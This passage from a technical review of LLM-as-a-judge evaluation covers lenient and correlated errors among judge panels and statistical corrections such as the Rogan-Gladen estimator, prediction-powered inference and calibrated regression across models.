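Kohli reworded the prompt for a whole panel of nine judges from seven families, which labelled pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The majority's accuracy was 72.0% with the original prompt, 72.5% with a reworded instruction and 72.9% with the three labels listed in reverse order. The effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. None of the prompts asked whether a label failed to apply, so the study did not test polarity.

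### Leniency across companies

Leniency is more widely shared than a lean towards either word. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues had 27 judges from seven model series assess runs by computer-using agents. Of these judges, 23 had a higher TPR than TNR, which makes them lenient by the signal detection formula. The four exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Sun and colleagues write that every judge's most common error is passing unfinished tasks. By their own rates, this is false for GPT-5.2, which rejected about 119 of the 440 successful runs and passed about 45 of the 579 failed ones. A developer could therefore use GPT-5.2 to offset more lenient judges. Choosing a judge from a different company is not enough, since GPT-4o was lenient and GPT-5.2 was strict, though both are OpenAI models.

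On the 284 hard runs, 17 of the 27 judges rejected fewer than half of the failures, and the judges rejected 41% of them on average. A large panel with these rejection rates and independent errors would pass most hard failures by majority vote. Sun and colleagues also tried a majority vote of the top three judges, which was about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict in 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence that the judges know different things and could correct one another. A pool with one judge that always passes runs and one that always rejects them would reach 100%. Some of the actual judges came close to always passing. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, passed 99.8% of successful runs and more than half of the failed ones.

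### Fourteen judges of programming comments

The 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* were mostly lenient, and their majority vote had a true negative rate (TNR) of 19.2%. A minority veto, in which four rejections are enough to reject an output, raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%.

If all 14 judges had a true negative rate of 25% and erred independently, the four-vote veto would catch 48% of the invalid comments. The table compares more of the results with what these assumptions predict.

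| Invalid comments | Actual panel (%) | Independent judges, TNR 25% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by every judge | 26 | 1.8 |
| Rejected by at least four judges | 30.9 | 48 |
| Rejected by the majority rule | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Rejected by every judge | 2 | almost 0 |

The share of invalid comments that all the judges missed is 26% in the paper's text and about 29% in a figure caption. Both figures are far higher than they would be if the judges' errors were independent, and so is the share that all the judges caught. Some invalid comments were evidently much easier to recognise than others.

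The comparison depends on the assumed TNR, since the judges' actual rates varied. The judges' average TNR equals the average number of rejections per invalid comment divided by 14, so the four voting results in the table put it between 17% and 32%.

If each judge independently caught 17% of invalid comments, the four-vote veto would catch only 20% of them, less than the actual panel caught, and only 7% would be missed by every judge. So the veto result alone does not prove that the judges' errors were correlated, but the number of comments that every judge missed is strong evidence that they were.

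The judges' errors on valid comments overlapped too. If each judge accepted 96% of valid comments and erred independently, four or more would reject the same valid comment only 0.2% of the time, but this happened 4.5% of the time. Perhaps several judges applied a stricter standard than the human experts.

The panel gained little from having 14 members because their errors overlapped in both classes. The veto's sensitivity is about 1.2, compared with 1.1 for a single judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. Fourteen independent judges with those rates would reach about 2.8 under the same rule.

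The veto improved the estimate of what share of each model's comments were valid. After the researchers had repaired some of the missing verdicts, its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, against 4.8 for the majority. The error was small partly because the veto's mistakes nearly cancelled out. Applied to the human-labelled comments, its rates imply that it would pass about 313 invalid comments, more than two thirds of all the invalid ones, and reject about 248 valid ones.

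Missing verdicts can also give a panel a tilt that none of its judges has. The majority rule accepted a comment only if eight judges called it valid, so a missing verdict counted against the comment. Before the repairs, the largest error under this rule was 14.8 points. The veto rule counted only rejections, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a pass, and the repairs made little difference.

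### When every judge passes a wrong answer

No rule based only on votes can separate two comments with identical votes. About 118 of the 453 invalid comments got a pass from all 14 judges, but so did about 3,200 valid ones. To reject the 118, a developer would have to reject the 3,200 as well, even if some judges were given more weight.

Lowering the threshold can therefore raise the TNR to at most 74%, or 71% if the caption's figure is right. Reaching that maximum would require the panel to reject a comment after a single objection. Only 58% of valid comments got the correct verdict from every judge, so the panel would reject up to about 2,300 valid comments to catch 335 invalid ones.

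Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence of validity than it would be if the judges were independent. In this dataset, 7.6% of all comments were invalid, as were about 3.6% of those that every judge approved. With 14 independent judges at the rates assumed above, about 0.3% of unanimously approved comments would be invalid.

Leniency may not explain all the unanimous passes. In some cases, none of the models may have recognised the programming mistake. A panel that often missed the same errors without being lenient helps separate the two explanations.

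In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) factual claims with no source to check them against. Half the claims were true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing a number or a name. The columns for "all three" count only false claims that GPT-4o had recognised as false, to exclude the hardest ones.

| Change | True claims accepted by majority (%) | False claims accepted by majority (%) | False claims accepted by all three (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
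|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 58 | 43 | 15.9 | 5.1 |
| Name | 64 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

All three judges accepted the same false claim more often than expected under independence, by a factor of 3.13 for numbers and 18.13 for names. The ratio for names is larger mainly because the expected rate is so small, and it is based on about nine claims, compared with about 34 for numbers.

The panel rejected around 40% of the true claims, so it was not generally lenient. By the signal detection formula, its majority vote had almost no tilt on numbers and was strict on names. The shared errors seem to come from claims that sounded plausible to all three models. When Zhou and Lin gave the judges a trusted reference, the panel no longer accepted any of these false claims unanimously.

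References did not always make the panel stricter. In another test, where the false claims contradicted themselves, adding references made the same three judges much more willing to accept claims. Without references, the majority accepted 55% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones. With references, it accepted all of the true claims and 14% of the false ones.

Stronger models also shared errors. The small judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims, while Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B unanimously accepted 21. The larger models may have shared more misconceptions or been more lenient.

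### Panels that are too harsh

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a shared tilt in the opposite direction. Jev, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated essays, dialogues and other texts on scales with several levels. On six of the seven datasets, all four gave lower ratings on average than the human raters did.

The gap was largest for essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, but none of the four judges put more than about 4% there. A majority vote could not correct this, because every judge was too harsh.

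The authors suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If so, the judges' harshness came at least partly from the prompt, and adding another model with the same instructions would probably not fix it. Rounding also widened the gap. Nearly half of the human averages for the essays were halfway between two levels, and rounding them up raised the human ratings by about 0.23 of a level.

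Perplexity's Decider, another typed decision model, was an exception, rating lower than the humans on four datasets and higher on three. On the essays, it rated half a level too low when the human averages were rounded up and almost exactly right when they were rounded down.

Rao and Callison-Burch also separated the shared harshness from shared mistakes on particular texts. On Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven datasets, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. So a common tilt could account for about half of the matching verdicts, while the rest of the agreement came from something specific to those texts.

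### Correlated errors and their direction

Most studies of correlated errors give less information about the direction of those errors. Kohli's simulation of independent judges, which already allows for any tilt, predicted that the majority would be right on about 94% of items. The actual figure was 72%, so a shared tilt cannot explain the 22-point gap.

The 51 items that all nine judges got wrong are weak evidence of a shared lean toward "contradiction". The judges gave that answer in 51% of these errors, compared with the 42% expected if every class had the same error rate and errors were evenly divided between the two wrong labels. With only 51 items, that difference could easily be chance. Comparing the 51% with the share of all items correctly labelled "contradiction", which is 16.5%, would exaggerate the lean, because those items can't be wrongly given that label.

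The panel's wrong answer was "entailment" in at most seven of the 51 cases, or 14%, compared with an expected 26%. This suggests the panel was reluctant to say that one sentence follows from another, which would be the opposite of leniency. But 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the dataset on which human annotators disagreed most, so many of the supposed errors are debatable.

Kohli did find one tilt that the whole panel shared. When choosing the better of two responses, all nine judges favoured the one labelled A, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. This is a position or label preference, so it does not show whether the judges would be lenient towards a single answer.

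*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were equivalent to only 1.41, although each was right more than 90% of the time. All these judges chose between two responses in random order. An error meant preferring the worse response, so the results cannot show whether the judges lean towards "yes" or towards passing an answer.

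A panel of repeated votes by one model has all of that model's tilts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

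## Correcting the verdicts

A developer can correct a judge's individual verdicts or only the total calculated from them. The individual verdicts need to be right if they are used to filter training data or reward a model, but an accurate total is enough to report what share of a model's answers is correct. Asking the question differently can help with both, while most corrections based on human labels fix only the total.

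### Averaging the two polarities

Suppose that, with probability a, a judge says "yes" regardless of the question and the answer. Otherwise, it assesses the answer and errs with probability e. The table shows how often it passes answers when a is 0.2 and e is 0.1.

| Question | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | a + (1 − a)(1 − e) = 92% | a + (1 − a)e = 28% |
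| Is it incorrect? | (1 − a)(1 − e) = 72% | (1 − a)e = 8% |
| Average of both | 82% | 18% |

The lean towards "yes" adds 20 points to both columns in the first row and nothing in the second. Averaging the two rows adds 10 points to each column, which makes the judge equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, with a TPR and a TNR of 82%. The gap between the columns is (1 − a)(1 − 2e), or 64 points, in every row, so averaging removes the lean without making the judge any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

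Averaging the two wordings can even make the reported score less accurate. If 80% of the answers are correct, the positive wording alone gives a pass rate of 79.2%, which is almost exactly right, while the average of both wordings gives 69.2%. Under the positive wording, the judge's lean towards "yes" had offset the correct answers it wrongly rejected.

Averaging works equally well for a word preference and for acquiescence, since both produce extra yeses. It doesn't correct leniency, because a judge that passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones under either wording has the same rates after averaging. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's results under the two wordings differed by 2.8 points, so averaging would have moved either by only 1.4 points. The leniency in *Beyond Consensus* was a much bigger problem.

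The method also needs a judge that understands the negative question. If the invented judge had no lean but overlooked the negation on 10% of answers, its gap would be 80 points under the positive wording and 64 under the negative one. Averaging the two would reduce the gap to 72 points.

Asking both questions doubles the number of requests. Putting each question to a random half of the answers avoids this, but it removes the lean only from the total, not from individual verdicts. A developer who only wants to compare two models can skip the correction if the lean is the same for both. With the invented judge, the measured difference between the models is 0.64 times the true difference under either wording.

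### Sending contradictions to a human

When a judge answers both wordings of a question, the developer also learns which verdicts conflict and can ask a human to settle them. This helps less if the judge tends to make the same mistakes under both wordings.

Suppose the invented judge forms one opinion of each answer and keeps it for both questions. It contradicts itself on 20% of the answers, and the human settles those. On the other 80% it is still wrong one time in ten, so 8% of all verdicts remain wrong. If its errors under the two wordings were independent, it would contradict itself on 31.5% of the answers, but only 2.2% of all verdicts would remain wrong. Real judges are probably closer to the first case, because the second question gives them no new evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit of asking both questions on real verdicts.

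A human who reviews only contradictory pairs of verdicts will miss the wrong answers that a lenient judge accepts under both phrasings of the question. Reviewing a random sample of the consistent pairs as well would reveal some of these errors.

Discarding the contradictions takes less work but can bias the score. Suppose half the answers are correct, and a judge contradicts itself on 10% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Among the answers that remain, 60% are correct, so the score is 10 points too high even if every remaining verdict is right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) raises the same concern about judges that abstain when unsure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that debiasing comparisons between answers can turn moderate differences in quality into ties, which hides real improvements.

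### Changing the labels

Replacing the yes/no labels with neutral letters, and varying the letters' meanings and order, removes a word preference but not acquiescence or leniency. It can also reveal a bias that the yes/no labels had hidden, as it did for GPT-5.6-Luna in Huang's tests. Combining the letters with both polarities of each question also removes acquiescence.

The options can also be full statements. To find out what a model knew without triggering its lean towards "no", Song and colleagues turned each yes/no question into a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They shuffled the three options three times and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way each time. A judge could likewise choose between "Sydney is the capital of Australia", "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" and "I don't know".

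This takes three requests per answer, and a person or a model has to write the statements. Discarding the unstable choices also creates the selection problem described above. The statements are not always neutral either, since GPT-4o favoured the positive ones when it lacked the facts.

### Adjusting the probabilities

If the readout gives probabilities, a developer can estimate the lean and subtract it. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Let v be the judge's support for the answer and m its lean towards "yes". The log-odds of "yes" are then

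ℓ₊ = v + m for "Is it correct?" and ℓ₋ = −v + m for "Is it incorrect?"

v is half the difference between the two log-odds of "yes", and m is half their sum. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the first question and 40% for the second. Then v is 1.30, which corresponds to a 79% probability that the answer is correct, and m is 0.90. An undecided judge with the same m would say "yes" 71% of the time.

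If the model's lean, m, is about the same for all answers, the developer can estimate it by asking both questions about a sample of answers. The developer can then ask only one question about each remaining answer and subtract the estimate from its score. The estimate applies only to the readout used to make it, because a model's lean can reverse under a different readout, as Qwen's did in Li and colleagues' tests.

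Another shortcut is to submit a blank answer and treat any lean in the verdict as bias. This is risky because a blank answer is usually wrong, so a good judge should reject it, and this method would count that rejection as bias.

None of this affects leniency, which is part of v. Correcting that still takes a stricter threshold, set with the help of labelled answers.

### Removing a bias that is not one

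Corrections made without labelled answers depend on the developer being right about what counts as bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses a method that removes a judge's apparent preference for some feature, such as length, before choosing the best few candidates. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people gave longer summaries better ratings, so removing the preference for length made the method worse at finding the best summaries. The share it found fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On a second dataset, Nectar, the share fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

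Subtracting an apparent lean towards "no" would also add an error if the lean came from neutral items, such as reviews that are neither positive nor negative.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a correction that does not require knowing the cause of a bias. The method measures how far a judge's scores move when something that should not matter, such as an answer's formatting, changes. It then shrinks all scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that such changes rarely move the scores by more than a set amount. For four judges, including GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B, the corrected scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99.

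The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem holds for any amount of noise below a maximum, including almost none, so the guarantee comes mostly from shrinking the scores. A judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy it. The method limits how much a measured bias can affect the scores, but it cannot make them more accurate.

### Correcting the pass rate

With some labelled answers, a developer can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge passes a share

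p = θ · TPR + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR) = θ(TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They developed it for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease.

The formula corrects for all three tilts because TPR and TNR reflect wrong verdicts whatever their cause. The developer must measure both rates with the same wording, labels and readout as the evaluation. The formula does not change individual verdicts.

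With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the formula's denominator is 0.21, so dividing by it multiplies any error in p by 4.8. If this judge passes 93.2% of the answers, the formula gives a true share of 86.7%. If chance raises the pass rate by one point, to 94.2%, the estimate rises to 91.4%. A pass rate of 97% would give an impossible 105%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that results below 0% or above 100% mean that the TPR and TNR are incompatible with the pass rate. The TPR and TNR may have been measured on the wrong population, though with a judge this weak the cause may simply be chance.

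The labelled sample adds its own error. If the judge has assessed n unlabelled answers, and the developer has labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test correctly classified 94% of infected and 97% of uninfected people, but correcting for its errors gave an estimate of 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's accuracy on uninfected people, because the validation study included only 32 of them. Evaluations of good models can have a similar shortage of wrong answers. If 7.5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about 15 wrong answers.

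*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends starting with a small pilot, such as ten correct and ten wrong answers, and then labelling more of whichever type contributes more to the error. Its simulations used a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, and 200 labelled answers. When these were split equally between correct and wrong answers, the corrected confidence intervals contained the true value of θ about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the few values of θ where the judge's errors cancel out. Dividing the 200 labels unevenly, as the paper recommends, made the corrected intervals shorter.

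### Using the human labels directly

A developer who has human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers could also ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that are correct. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, so it leaves out their direct evidence about how many answers are correct.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both. It takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 94% of the unlabelled answers, and on the labelled ones passes 95% where humans pass 92%, the estimate is 94 − 3 = 91%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

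estimate = (human pass rate) + λ · (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers),

where λ is the weight that minimises the variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. The table applies their formulas to two invented judges, with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers. Each cell gives the standard error in percentage points.

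| Method | TPR 96%, TNR 25%, 92.5% of answers correct | TPR and TNR 90%, 50% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| PPI | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| PPI++ | 1.8 | 2.4 |

For the lenient judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more than four times as uncertain as an estimate from the human labels alone, and even PPI++ hardly improves on the labels-only estimate. The second judge is worth using with any of the three methods.

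*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition for the Rogan-Gladen estimator to beat human labels when the judge can assess unlimited answers. If the judge's true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must be at least about 85%. If both are 90%, the estimator is better only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of seven judges tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

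The older estimator's one advantage is that it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the set being evaluated, as long as the judge's two rates are the same on both sets. PPI would be biased in that case because it assumes that both sets come from the same population.

### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues derived a limit on how far any unbiased correction can reduce the need for human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, n human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, however many verdicts the judge provides. When the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it judges, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

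The lenient judge is right on 90.7% of the answers, and 92.5% of all the answers are correct. But its ρ² is only 0.06, so 200 labels combined with an unlimited number of its verdicts give only as precise an estimate as 212 labels alone.

A judge can agree with humans often without reducing the number of human labels needed. If 90% of a model's answers are correct and a judge passes 90% of all answers at random, it agrees with humans 82% of the time and its pass rate is exactly right. But ρ is zero, and a developer who didn't already know that the pass rate was right would need as many human labels to check it as to measure the model directly.

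In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat. These models are old, but the limit is a theorem, so it also applies to newer ones.

This limit does not apply to all judging. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges can cut labelling by up to a factor of four. Such a judge is realistic when judging is easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference answer, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges did.

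### A regression over many judges and models

*Beyond Consensus* estimates the quality of many models at once, including models whose answers nobody has labelled. If gᵢ is the share of model i's comments that are valid, judge j should pass a share

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ · TPRⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − TNRⱼ)

of them. Fourteen judges assessing fourteen models provide 196 observed pass rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns: one g for each model and two rates for each judge.

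Pass rates alone cannot determine what share of each model's comments is valid, even when there seem to be more than enough observations. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% assesses two models whose comments are 90% and 80% valid. It passes 93.9% of the first model's comments and 91.8% of the second's. A judge with the same TPR and a TNR of 46% would produce the same pass rates if the comments were 95% and 90% valid. Adding judges or models does not help, because all the judges' TNRs and all the models' validity rates can change together in this way without changing any pass rate. Without labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 percentage points.

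*Beyond Consensus* therefore adds a calibration term to the quantity that the regression minimises:

loss = (misfit to the pass rates) + 2 · E(g) + 1 · E(TPR) + 10 · E(TNR).

Each E is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated values and those measured on the labelled sets. The heavy weight on TNR forces the regression to account for the judges missing most invalid comments. The researchers chose the weights by trying many combinations. If they used the same six labelled models to choose the weights and to run the test, the results are somewhat optimistic.

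The regression needed only one labelled model to match the best voting rule, the four-vote veto, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With five labelled models, the regression's published maximum error was 1.2 points. That figure is actually the average of six tests, each on the one model left after calibrating on the other five, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest error among six models. If the regression's errors followed a bell curve, the largest of six would typically be about 2.5 points.

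Five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Guessing, without a judge, that each model matches the average of the other five would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error.

Labelling the five additional models took about 200 hours. Each new model then needs no labels, but every judge has to assess its comments.

### When the judge's rates change

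The regression assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model it assesses. Using rates measured on one model's answers to correct another model's score relies on the same assumption.

When most answers are correct, a small drop in the TPR can distort the corrected score more than a larger drop in the TNR. Suppose a developer assumes a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and 92.5% of the new model's answers are correct. If the TNR is really 20%, the corrected score is 1.8 points too high. If instead the TPR is really 94%, the score is 8.8 points too low.

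Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam of academic knowledge. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
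| Rogan-Gladen, same rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of −49 to −19. The judge's TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate rates gave an interval of −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results.

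In mathematics, the judge's rates did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a false difference between the models. When two models are nearly tied, a developer therefore cannot rely on finding no significant difference in the rates as evidence that a shared correction is safe.

*Beyond Consensus* gives some evidence that the assumption can work, since its regression predicted unlabelled models fairly well. But those models did the same task and were mostly of similar quality. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a compromise, an estimator that can use different rates for different groups of outputs.

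The safest approach is to label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that with such a sample, the corrected estimate has little bias even if error rates vary from case to case. Without one, the developer has to model the variation. PPI++ also needs a random sample, so a developer who has one has little reason to use the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

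Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is corrected, which estimator produced it, how many labelled answers were used and which models they came from. The report should also give TPR and TNR with confidence intervals, separately for each model in a comparison. Because a tilt can depend on the wording, the labels and the readout, a developer should publish those too. If the rates are poor or differ between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.
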